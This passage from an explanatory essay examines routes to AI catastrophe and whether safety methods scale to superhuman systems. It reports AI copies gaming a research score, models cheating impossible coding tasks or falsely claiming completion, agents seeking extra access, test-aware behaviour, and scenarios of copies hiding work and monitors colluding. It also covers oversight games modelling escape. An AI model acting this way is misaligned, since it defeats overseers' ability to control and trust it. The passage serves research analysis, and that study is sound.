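Bales and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty: "10 percent more intelligent" may not mean anything. Proportionality requires intelligence to be a quantity that can be multiplied. If people can only rank systems from less to more intelligent, nobody can state the thesis. Legg and Hutter's measure would supply the needed numbers only in theory. Bales and colleagues also cite critics such as David Thorstad, who expects the rapid growth of recent decades to level off. In the argument's defense, they note that proportionality need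 hold only for enough steps to reach superintelligence, and that each step could take years of trial and error. They conclude that neither side has made a fully convincing case.

This dispute matters for estimating how likely catastrophe is, but it doesn't affect Yudkowsky and Soares's main claim, which is about what happens if anyone builds a superintelligence.

### Carlsmith's three properties

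Bales and colleagues list three ways AI systems might gain enough power to cause a catastrophe, and only the first requires superintelligence. The systems might be far more capable than people, there might be a great many of them, or people might hand power over to them because they are useful.

The most carefully worked-out argument without the label comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote it for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers systems with three properties:

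- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** its model of the world is good enough to show what would follow from gaining or losing power over people.

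A system could have all three properties and still be worse than people at many things. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, plans its moves but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the game. A strategically aware system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if people tried to switch it off. Carlsmith deliberately sets the bar low. He thinks a system needs these properties to be a threat of this kind, but that some systems that have them would not be very threatening.

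His argument also doesn't require a sudden leap in ability or a single machine that dominates the world. People could lose control to many systems that compete with one another, just as chimpanzees are at the mercy of humans even though no single human rules the world. He divides the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

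| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with the three properties | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
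| The problem grows until nearly all people have permanently lost power | 40% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises gives about 5 percent. When he tried low and high values, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. The figures are one person's judgement, but they are useful because they show where he thinks the argument is weak.

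Carlsmith's figures also give a rough idea of how much superintelligence would add to the risk. He puts the chance that the systems' power-seeking ends in the permanent loss of human power at 40 percent, partly because people might fight back and win. If a superintelligence would win 95 percent of the time, the overall estimate would rise from 5 to about 12 percent. Assuming that people build such systems, it would rise from 10 to about 23 percent. Superintelligence might raise some of the other figures too, since a more capable system could hide its aims better during testing. But even a 95 percent chance of winning would leave the total far below certainty, because the system might not seek power in the first place.

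Many objections to the classic argument also apply to Carlsmith's version. The psychologist Steven Pinker points out that people design AI systems and can choose to make safe ones, and that companies have good commercial reasons to avoid causing a disaster. Eric Drexler argues that people could get the benefits of advanced AI from systems that have no goals of their own in the relevant sense. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think that a machine with the kind of general intelligence needed to threaten humanity would also reflect on its goals and might change them. Bales and colleagues reply that many people have threatened large parts of humanity without reflecting morally on their goals in this way.

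The AI researcher Ben Goertzel raises a stronger objection, that safety depends on the goals future systems actually have, which training and human intentions will constrain. If the goals developers instil do not reward power-seeking, it would hardly matter that most conceivable goals do. The Hugging Face agents did seek extra access to pass a test, as instrumental convergence would predict. That shows that some training produces this behaviour in some circumstances, but not that a system would keep seeking power at the scale Carlsmith has in mind.

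Carlsmith expects early failures to serve as warnings, which is one reason he puts the probability of the trillion-dollar damage at only 65 percent. But he doubts warnings would be enough. For example, if developers penalise a system for lying, they may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. This risk grows with a system's capability but begins well below superintelligence.

### Human-level copies in large numbers

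Karnofsky's post asks whether machines about as capable as people could defeat humanity by outnumbering it. His calculation starts from the fact that training a large model takes vastly more computing than running one copy of it. He measures computing in FLOP, single additions or multiplications, and assumes that the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. The computers that trained it could then supply

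10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

of running time. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so this comes to roughly 300 million years of work, or 300 million copies running for a year. That is about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky adds that the copies could earn money to rent more computers, and do research into running more copies on each one.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. Karnofsky took them from a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, but he assumes that running each copy takes about a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate, and that training uses about ten times its central estimate of the computing available in 2036. Using both central estimates reduces the result a hundredfold, to about 3 million copies. Karnofsky considers his choices conservative because if human-level AI arrived later, developers would have more computing and could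 run more copies.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a newer estimate. He writes that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, given the computing clusters projected for about 2027, and that each copy could take in information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed. At 100 times human speed, 3 million copies would do as much as Karnofsky's 300 million. Amodei warns that the physical world or the software the copies work with may slow them down. For example, a copy running a chemistry experiment would still have to wait for the reaction to finish.

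To overthrow humanity, the AI copies would have to work together as well as be numerous. Karnofsky assumes that they do, "for some weird reason", because he is asking whether they could succeed and leaves their motives for later posts. Whether they would actually do so is an open question, and all the doubts about AI goals apply to it. Copies of one model might cooperate more easily than strangers do, and the agents at Hugging Face cooperated without being told to. But hundreds of millions of copies would be extremely hard for anyone to organise, including the copies themselves.

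People could also switch off the computers. Karnofsky replies that the systems might behave well until companies had spread them throughout the economy, then rent servers through human allies or hide their work from the companies that run them. This is possible, but many copies would have to keep a secret for a long time while people used other AI systems to look for signs of trouble. Karnofsky has to assume that many of the monitoring systems would join in.

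Whether this route avoids superintelligence is also debatable. Genewein and colleagues' bar for ASI corresponds to a few hundred thousand years of expert work, and Karnofsky's copies could do about a thousand times that much in one year. If they coordinated well, the population might count as an ASI, although no single copy would. The Cold Takes argument therefore shows that catastrophe does not require a superintelligent individual, but leaves open whether ordinary minds could take over without being superintelligent as a group.

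### Misuse with a few dangerous skills

Catastrophe through deliberate misuse requires much less of an AI system, because a person supplies the goal. Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside treat malicious use as a separate source of catastrophe in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). A system could help terrorists make a pandemic virus and still be very bad at running a company or proving theorems. It would not need to have goals of its own or resist being switched off, so the disputes about orthogonality and instrumental convergence do not affect this risk.

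Software built for a single purpose can already do part of such work. Kasirzadeh cites a 2022 study in which a drug-discovery company investigated whether its kind of software could design toxic molecules resembling the nerve agent VX. An attacker would still have to obtain the ingredients, make the substance and release it. The misuse argument's weak point is its assumption that AI removes the obstacle that actually stops attackers. In the laboratory trial with novices, models from mid-2025 did not measurably do so.

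A misuse catastrophe also need not cause extinction. An engineered disease could kill millions and leave most of humanity alive, with its institutions damaged but working. That possibility is reason enough to worry, even without ASI, for anyone who cares about deaths on that scale, but someone who cares only about extinction would still need a reason to think that nobody would survive or rebuild.

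### Slow routes to catastrophe

Catastrophe might also come without a decisive attack. Kasirzadeh contrasts the usual "decisive" picture, in which a sudden event ends or cripples humanity, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

She draws on systems analysis, the study of how parts of a complicated whole affect one another. An initial disturbance spreads along the connections between parts, feeds back on itself and grows. Near a critical threshold, a small disturbance can shift the whole system into a different state. One failed power station can bring down a grid this way, because other stations have to take over its load and may fail in turn.

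Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Hackers use household devices to attack power grids, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. For example, a public that trusts nothing cannot easily agree on how to respond to mass unemployment.

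The scenario shows how harms might combine, but Kasirzadeh does not estimate how likely this is or say where the critical threshold would lie. She also includes small private laboratories using AI to make deadlier pathogens. That is more than a minor disruption, so the scenario is persuasive partly because it includes misuse.

Karnofsky is sceptical of this kind of catastrophe. In the Cold Takes post, he observes that civilisation came through two world wars and enormous social and technological change without seeming close to collapse. He says that if unemployment and propaganda were the main dangers of AI, he would probably still be working to help people in poor countries. This is a good reason to doubt that collapse would be permanent, but a weaker objection to the claim that AI could do immense damage, since the world wars killed tens of millions of people without ending civilisation.

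Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe another slow route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that governments and companies serve ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI could do all this work more cheaply, those institutions would have less reason to do what people wanted, and people would have less power to make them. In their account, this could happen even if the economy flourished and the AI systems always obeyed their owners.

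In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre describes how this might feel to an executive whose competitors use AI advisers. Her own AI's advice keeps turning out to be good, and eventually she only clicks "yes, go ahead". She cannot stop because her company would fall behind.

This route requires AI that can replace people in most important work, which is closer to AGI than to ASI. Its weakest premise is that every attempt to keep people in charge would fail because of competition. Voters could tax AI companies and share out the proceeds, or require human decisions in courts and armies, while they still had the power. Competition between countries makes such rules harder to maintain, but countries maintain costly labour and environmental laws despite it.

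### Aguirre's combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre also argues that machines are dangerous when they combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. AlphaFold is superhuman but narrow, while a chatbot that waits for a person to approve each action is general but has little autonomy. Aguirre would let people build very capable tools as long as the tools didn't combine all three properties at a superhuman level.

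Aguirre's condition resembles Carlsmith's but is harder to meet. Carlsmith's system needs to excel only at some tasks that bring power, whereas Aguirre's full AGI performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at or above the level of top experts. An AI system that is superb at hacking autonomously but has few other skills might meet Carlsmith's condition but not Aguirre's.

Aguirre concedes that AI at the level of ordinary people or even experts might be manageable, since the world already more or less manages many clever people with plans of their own. But he argues that competing companies and the AI systems themselves would continue development to superintelligence, which he thinks nobody could control. In his view, AGI could still cause war or mass unemployment, but AI becomes almost certainly uncontrollable only at superintelligence. The label therefore matters much more to his case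 for permanent loss of control than to Carlsmith's.

Aguirre supports that last claim with Ashby's law of requisite variety, which says roughly that a controller needs as many possible responses as the thing it controls has ways to vary. A person would have far too few to control a superintelligence. Aguirre says that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact", though he admits in a note that the formal results have not had the scrutiny of pure mathematics. The law is a better argument against complete control than against control of a few important outcomes. A driver, for example, steers a car without managing every part of the engine. The main question is whether people could keep that limited control while the machine was trying to take it away, and the law does not answer it.

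### What the different routes require

The routes differ both in the machine they need and in where they are most likely to fail.

| Route | Capability it needs | Weakest premise |
|---|---|---|
| Classic argument (Bostrom; Yudkowsky and Soares) | ASI with goals of its own | Its goals would almost certainly lead it to destroy or disempower people |
| Power-seeking (Carlsmith) | Better than the best humans at some powerful tasks, with planning and strategic awareness | Developers deploy power-seeking systems, and people fail to stop them |
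| Numbers (Cold Takes) | Human-level AI that is cheap to copy | The copies unite against people |
| Misuse (Hendrycks and colleagues) | A few dangerous skills | AI removes the obstacle that stops attackers |
| Accumulating harms (Kasirzadeh) | AI much like today's, in very wide use | The harms combine into a collapse that is permanent |
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | AI that replaces people in most important work | Nobody can stop the competition to hand over control |
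| Autonomy, generality and intelligence (*Keep the Future Human*) | Full AGI that leads to ASI | Nobody halts development before control is lost |

Catastrophe is possible if any one of these routes could lead to it. Suppose, for illustration, that five of them were independent and each had a 2 percent chance of leading to catastrophe. The chance that at least one would is almost 10 percent. The routes are not really independent, since good regulation might block several at once and a reckless race might open them all. But someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible would still have to find a separate flaw in each of the other routes before dismissing the danger.

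Near-certain extinction is a much more demanding claim, because every step of the classic argument has to be nearly certain. If people build a superintelligence, four steps remain. The chance of catastrophe is then 66 percent if each step is 90 percent likely, and 96 percent if each is 99 percent likely. Superintelligence makes the step in which the machine wins much more plausible than it would be for a weaker system. It does less to establish that the machine would have harmful goals, and the last step still requires a reason why the machine would kill everyone instead of just taking control.

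Yudkowsky and Soares think they can supply that confidence because so few of the goals an AI could have would let people survive. Goertzel's objection applies here too, since developers do not pick goals at random. Yudkowsky and Soares have to reply that present training gives developers too little influence over what a system ends up wanting. The boat-racing and shield-collecting systems show that training can fail to produce the intended behavior, but not that it must fail badly enough to kill everyone. Bales and colleagues consider it unsettled whether capable AI systems are likely to seek power, and recommend reading the arguments as a case for plausibility, well short of proof.

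The claim that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone therefore depends on both the label and a separate, pessimistic view of training. A person could expect ASI within ten years but reject that view, or accept it and worry just as much about the weaker systems Carlsmith describes.

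## Whether safety methods for present systems carry over to superhuman ones

A funder who expects superintelligence might still spend the whole budget on present systems if the methods that make them safe would also work on superhuman ones. The label would then add little to a research agenda. How much it adds depends on carry-over, the share of the benefit from present safety work that would also hold for superhuman systems.

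In *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, an early paper on this question, Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) argued that safety methods for present systems would largely carry over to superhuman ones. They saw an "organic continuum" between the safety problems of contemporary AI and those of superintelligence, and thought researchers could work on both without tension. One example is transparency. If a medical system recommends an unusual treatment and the doctors can't follow its reasons, they may not know what to do when the patient reacts badly. People would want to understand a superintelligence's reasons too, but the same solution may not work for both. Doctors can check an explanation against their medical knowledge, whereas nobody could check reasoning that goes beyond what any person knows.

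### When people can no longer judge the work

Developers steer today's chatbots largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare the chatbot's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answers they prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This works well as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones.

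*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes how training on human ratings could fail for superhuman systems. Suppose a superhuman assistant writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. Training on their ratings would then reward code that looks right to them, whether or not it is right.

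A system can cause this problem without being an ASI, because it only has to be better than its overseers at the task it is doing. A model that outperformed every programmer but knew no medicine would cause the problem only for code. The label describes the extreme case, in which no human expert in any field could check the system's work.

Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two main lines of work. In one, AI systems compete in front of a weaker judge, for example by debating opposite sides of a question, so that each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In the other, researchers study whether weak evaluators can judge or train stronger models directly. Researchers have also proposed splitting a hard task into parts that people can check.

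Some of this helps people today. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people working on difficult tasks with an unreliable chatbot did substantially better than the chatbot alone and better than they did without it. This is encouraging, but a 2022 chatbot is very different from a system that outperforms its users at nearly everything and might have reasons to mislead them.

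### A weak teacher and a strong student

Nobody can yet run the real experiment, in which people supervise a superhuman model. Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, built a stand-in for it by giving a weak model the part of the people. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect teaching. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

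PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

Suppose the weak teacher gets 60 percent of the questions right, and the large model gets 90 percent after perfect teaching but 75 percent after learning from the weak teacher. The PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5, so the weak teaching recovered half the gap. A large model that does no better than its weak teacher has a PGR of 0.

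Burns and colleagues suggest that a student model can outperform its teacher, even though it is trained to copy the teacher's labels, because a large model has already learned most of what it needs from its general training. The labels then only have to indicate the right task, and the student may learn the intended task instead of the teacher's mistakes.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" reports experiments in which stronger "student" models from the GPT-4 family learned from the answers of weaker "teachers". The students beat their teachers almost everywhere, but they recovered very different shares of the gap between the teacher's performance and what the student achieves when trained on correct answers. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40 percent when the teacher was only somewhat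 weaker and almost nothing when it was much weaker. In reward modelling, where the model predicts which answers people prefer, they usually recovered about 10 percent. That is the most worrying result, because reward models are central to how developers now train chatbots.

Simple changes helped on some tasks. One change rewarded the student for keeping its own confident answers when they conflicted with the teacher's. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical PGR on the language questions from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. Training in stages, with each model teaching a slightly larger one, helped on chess but did little for the language questions and nothing for reward modelling. No method worked on every task. Burns and colleagues concluded that present training methods will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

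They also explain why the experiment may overstate how well weak teachers work. Their models had read a great deal of human writing, so they had already seen human-level answers to many of the questions, but no superhuman model will have read superhuman answers. Future models will also be very good at predicting what people would say, and might give the answer that a human supervisor expects. Large models in the experiment were surprisingly bad at copying a smaller model's mistakes, which may have protected them from this problem. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical paper, finds a similar danger in training a student for too long, because it starts to learn its teacher's errors. The paper also finds that the main limits come from the quality of the weak teacher and from the training objective.

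By 2026, AI systems were working on the problem. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two human researchers spent seven days on existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 with a pair of small open models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding, and their second-best method made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training, it found no statistically significant improvement.

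The company thinks this may reflect the limits of an early trial, which tested only one idea and used a simple score. The result still suggests that safety methods may not carry over, because this one came close to a perfect score on one pair of models and had no measurable effect on another. Some of the copies also tried to game the score. In mathematics, one found that the most common answer was usually correct and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the teacher.

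A deeper problem with the score of 0.97 is that calculating a PGR requires the correct answers. The copies of Claude could improve so quickly because a server kept sending them their PGR, but nobody would have the correct answers for work that no person can judge. Methods developed on the stand-in might still work on a superhuman model, but there would be no PGR to guide the search there.

### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

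Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how much of a disadvantage an overseer can tolerate. They had language models play four games in which an overseer, the Guard, faces an opponent, the Houdini, that tries to get past it. They gave each model a rating in each role, using the Elo system from chess. The Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

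where G and H are the two players' ratings in that game. Equal ratings give 50 percent, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins about 9 percent of the time.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, and the relationship depended heavily on the game. In a debate, where the Guard is the judge, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters did barely better than weaker ones. When the task was to find a hidden flaw in a computer program, extra ability helped the attacker more than the inspector. This was because more capable attackers were more likely to write a program that worked, not because they hid their flaws better.

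From these trends the researchers estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the overseer in general ability. The estimates were 51.7 percent for debate, 13.5 percent for the party game Mafia, 10.0 percent for the hidden flaws and 9.4 percent for a simulated escape from an AI company. The debate figure is barely above the 50 percent a judge would get by guessing. All the rates fell further for stronger systems.

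These estimates already allow for oversight in steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Adding steps makes each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage in some game over a Houdini of the same general ability, and the final model to be overseen is 800 points more capable than the first Guard. With one step, the Guard is effectively 400 points behind and wins 9 percent of the time. With two steps, each contest is even, and the chance of winning both is 25 percent. Four steps raise the chance of overall success to about 33 percent, but eight lower it to 27 percent because there are more chances to fail. Without the initial advantage, adding steps only lowers the chance of success.

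The games are much simpler than real oversight, and the models role-played deception only because a prompt told them to, so the percentages are weak evidence about any future system. The finding that oversight may work well on tasks that favour the overseer is more useful, because researchers can look for such tasks. A developer whose staff can still check everything has much less need of that research.

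### Ten failures that AI researchers reduced

The best recent evidence that present safety methods carry over to superhuman systems comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In this study, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten familiar failures in small open models, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), obeying instructions hidden in a document, inventing facts, revealing private information, deception and power-seeking. Teams of five agents worked for up to two days, reading the literature, proposing training methods, trying each for about 30 minutes on a single chip and sharing their results.

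The score on each benchmark was the percentage of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the new method closed. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores across three to five benchmarks. This target is strict because a method that closes 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has a geometric mean of zero, even though its ordinary average is 53 percent.

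The agents found methods that worked on all ten failures. In every case, the model trained with the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, compared with 20 percent for human researchers. This comparison favors the agents, because their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the people had up to eight hours and no chance to revise their ideas. An earlier agent, described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), had also reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safety training.

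If fixes found on small models work on larger ones, some of them might keep working as models improve. But the original models had only two to seven billion parameters, and a model 4.7 times larger is still far from superhuman. In a separate trial that comes closer to the real problem, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early Opus model's score on an automated audit of the ten failures to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. It used about 2,400 examples, at least a hundred times fewer than some published training programmes.

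So a weaker model can help to align a stronger one. But the two models scored almost the same on an index of general capability (156 and 158), and people could still read the stronger model's answers and recognise flattery or a lie. The researchers did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

Chen and colleagues first published the work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title fits the evidence better because it drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". People already understand all ten failures well enough to have built tests for them. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that agents have no measure to optimize when a failure is so new or rare that no benchmark exists.

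### Test awareness and readable reasoning

A good benchmark score is much weaker evidence of safety if a model behaves well because it detects a test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported an attempt to train models not to act covertly against their instructions. In OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent across a wide range of tests. But after training, the models' reasoning also referred more often to the possibility that they were in a test. When the researchers edited that reasoning, covert actions were less frequent if it treated the situation as a test and more frequent if it did not. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests.

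The opposite mistake is also dangerous, as when Claude Mythos 5 attacked real computers after concluding that it was in a simulation. In both cases, a test poorly predicts what the model will do elsewhere. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model more aware of being tested. That helps only as long as people can detect the awareness, and a model much more perceptive than its testers could notice clues they did not know they had left.

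People can also read the reasoning a model writes while it works. Monitorability is how well that reasoning lets them tell what the model is doing, and the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in depended on it. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less monitorable. This is a bad sign for whether present safety methods will carry over to superhuman systems, because one of the most useful methods became weaker in a newer model before anyone had built an ASI.

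However, one model does not establish a trend, and greater capability may not be the cause. Developers decide how to train a model's reasoning, and they might be able to keep it readable if they accept lower performance. Chen and colleagues suggest using monitorability benchmarks to train automated researchers whose reasoning shows more faithfully what they are doing. Such research is useful now and might be useful later, though a superhuman model could still reason honestly in steps that no reader can follow.

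### Safety research that nobody can check

Many people in the field hope to close the remaining gap by having AI systems do the research. Each generation of models would help show that the next is safe, and people would hand over more of the work as the models improved. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that this plan could produce convincing safety assessments that are badly wrong, even if none of the AI systems is trying to sabotage the work.

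Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing a program that has to run, has a clear test of success. Experts can reasonably disagree about the result of a fuzzy task because it has no such test. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, like deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those where human judgement is systematically wrong. An important example is deciding whether a set of experiments shows that a new model is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective.

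Combining evidence is difficult even when every experiment is sound. Suppose ten studies each have a 50 percent chance of missing a scheming model. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.1 percent. But if there is a 10 percent chance that they all share a false assumption that would make every study miss the model, the chance that all ten miss it rises to about 10 percent. A reviewer who overlooks the shared assumption would be far too confident, even after assessing each study correctly.

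AI systems that do research could make such errors harder to find. Copies of one model have the same training and may share blind spots. If people reward research that looks correct to them, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human researcher would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals its purpose to the model being tested.

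Present models already produce misleading work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures showing that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29 percent of samples. People can catch much of this now. The claim that it will become harder to catch rests on an argument about incentives and similarity between models, and Bowkis and colleagues have not measured the effect. The argument is plausible, and the April experiment at Anthropic supports it a little, since the copies of Claude looked for shortcuts even on a task with a clear score.

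### One critical attempt or many small ones

Science usually survives mistakes of this kind because later work corrects them. Bowkis and colleagues recall that most nineteenth-century physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, until experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity led them to abandon it. Physicists could be wrong about the aether for decades without serious harm, but someone who wrongly concludes that a superhuman system is safe might not have a chance to correct the mistake.

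Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can fail and try again only until an AI system is able to overpower humanity. After that, a failure would be final, so methods developed on weaker systems would have to work on the first critical attempt, under conditions in which nobody had been able to test them. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot reach to repair after launch. Engels and colleagues also write that people may get only one chance with the first superhuman systems.

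The main reply is that AI systems will probably fail in small ways before they fail in large ones. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quote this argument from a conversation with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who expected people to learn from the smaller failures and not just patch them. His example was fairness, which became a large research field after people noticed AI systems treating some groups unfairly. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that nobody knows how quickly AI will improve or how it will fail, so it is prudent to prepare for the worst case.

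The events of 2026 provide some support for both sides. OpenAI changed its training and monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in, as Shah would have predicted. Earlier, when the agents were using a piece of software as a message board, OpenAI repaired the software, which looks more like patching.

Burns and colleagues make a more practical case for going step by step. Researchers had long had to choose between theory about superhuman systems and experiments on present ones that left out the main difficulty, supervising a system more capable than its supervisor. By using a weak model to supervise a stronger one, they can study that difficulty now and improve their methods through repeated experiments. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, its developers might also need to extend those methods only slightly each time.

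Small leaps can add up to a large risk if each failure is permanent. With a 10 percent chance of irreversible failure at each generation, the chance of avoiding one falls below half after seven generations. The risk therefore depends mainly on whether failures are permanent. As long as people can switch off a system and replace it, a mistaken safety assessment wastes money and perhaps kills people, but the next assessment can be better. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that people will lose this ability to recover at some point if they build systems that can defeat every attempt to stop them. They are less convincing if they mean that earlier work is nearly useless, because an engineer who has fixed a thousand smaller failures is still better prepared than one who has fixed none. However, nobody can say in advance which model will be the first that people cannot recall, and it may not meet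 any definition of ASI.

### Which problems are shared

Safety problems differ widely in how much of today's work on them would still be useful for superhuman systems. Some problems are much the same at any level of capability. Others already exist in present systems and become harder as models improve, and a few hardly arise until people can no longer judge the models' work. These groupings are partly a matter of judgement and could change with better evidence.

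| Research problem | Carry-over | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating tests from real networks | Shared | Any capable agent needs it, though a stronger one may need stricter isolation |
| Sycophancy, bias and leaks of private data | Shared | People know what the failure looks like, and fixes have worked on somewhat larger models |
| Cheating on tasks to get a better score | Partly shared | People can catch many present cases, but may miss subtler ones |
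| Models that recognise tests | Partly shared | Researchers can study it now, but a superhuman model may notice clues that they miss |
| Readable reasoning | Partly shared | It helps now, but may fail when people can't follow the steps |
| Learning from a weaker teacher | Partly shared | Stand-ins exist, but nobody will have the correct answers to check superhuman work |
| Judging arguments that no person can follow | Specific to superhuman systems | Human experts can still check most important arguments |
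| Showing that a safety method works above human level | Specific to superhuman systems | Every direct test so far uses models that people can judge |
| Getting a deployment right when nobody could reverse it | Specific to superhuman systems | Developers can still withdraw or retrain present models |

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy think the overlap makes it unnecessary to divide the field into near-term and long-term work. That view is reasonable for the problems in the upper part of the table. A researcher who wants to stop models from leaking private data doesn't need a view on superintelligence, and the result may be useful either way. The case is weaker for the last three problems, because a company that sells present systems has little commercial reason to pay for methods that would matter only when its own experts could no longer check a model's work.

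Some sceptics say it is too early to work on these problems. In 2015 the computer scientist Michael Littman, whom Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also quote, compared proposals for controlling AGI to designing airbags before anyone had thought of the car. Researchers have since found better stand-ins for the problem of supervising superhuman systems. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having non-specialists use the method being tested to supervise an AI system on a task that specialists can judge easily. The specialists would then check how well the non-specialists had done. Another option is to use finished research projects whose results the AI system has not seen.

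Such experiments would cost little compared with training a frontier model, and they could show that a method fails before anyone depends on it, but not that it would succeed with a system that outperforms the specialists too. The evidence so far supports only a rough ordering of problems, with high carry-over for failures that people can recognise and much less for work they cannot judge. It doesn't support the single percentage that funders may want when they compare causes.

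## How the prospect of superintelligence changes a ranking of priorities

Funders have to compare causes even without a reliable figure for carry-over, because money given to one project can't go to another. Yampolskiy (2021), an earlier survey also called *AI Risk Skepticism*, sorts the objections to worrying about AI risk and separates those about priorities from the technical ones. This distinction is useful because someone can accept that ASI might kill everyone and still think that present harms deserve the next grant. Someone who doubts that ASI will ever exist may also want to spend a little on the risk in case they are wrong.

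### The *Nature* editorial and the replies to it

In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. It dismissed talk of existential risk as fearmongering, in contrast to serious discussion of actual risks. Others had already made similar points. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, warned against science fiction "dressed up as science" and wanted attention on current problems. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) added that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, like the pandemic and the war in Ukraine at the time.

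The philosopher Huw Price thought the editorial had broken a basic rule of risk management. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) states that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many people for heart attacks they are not having, because missing a real one would do so much harm. A criminal court lets some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse. In both cases, the burden of proof depends on how much harm each kind of error would do.

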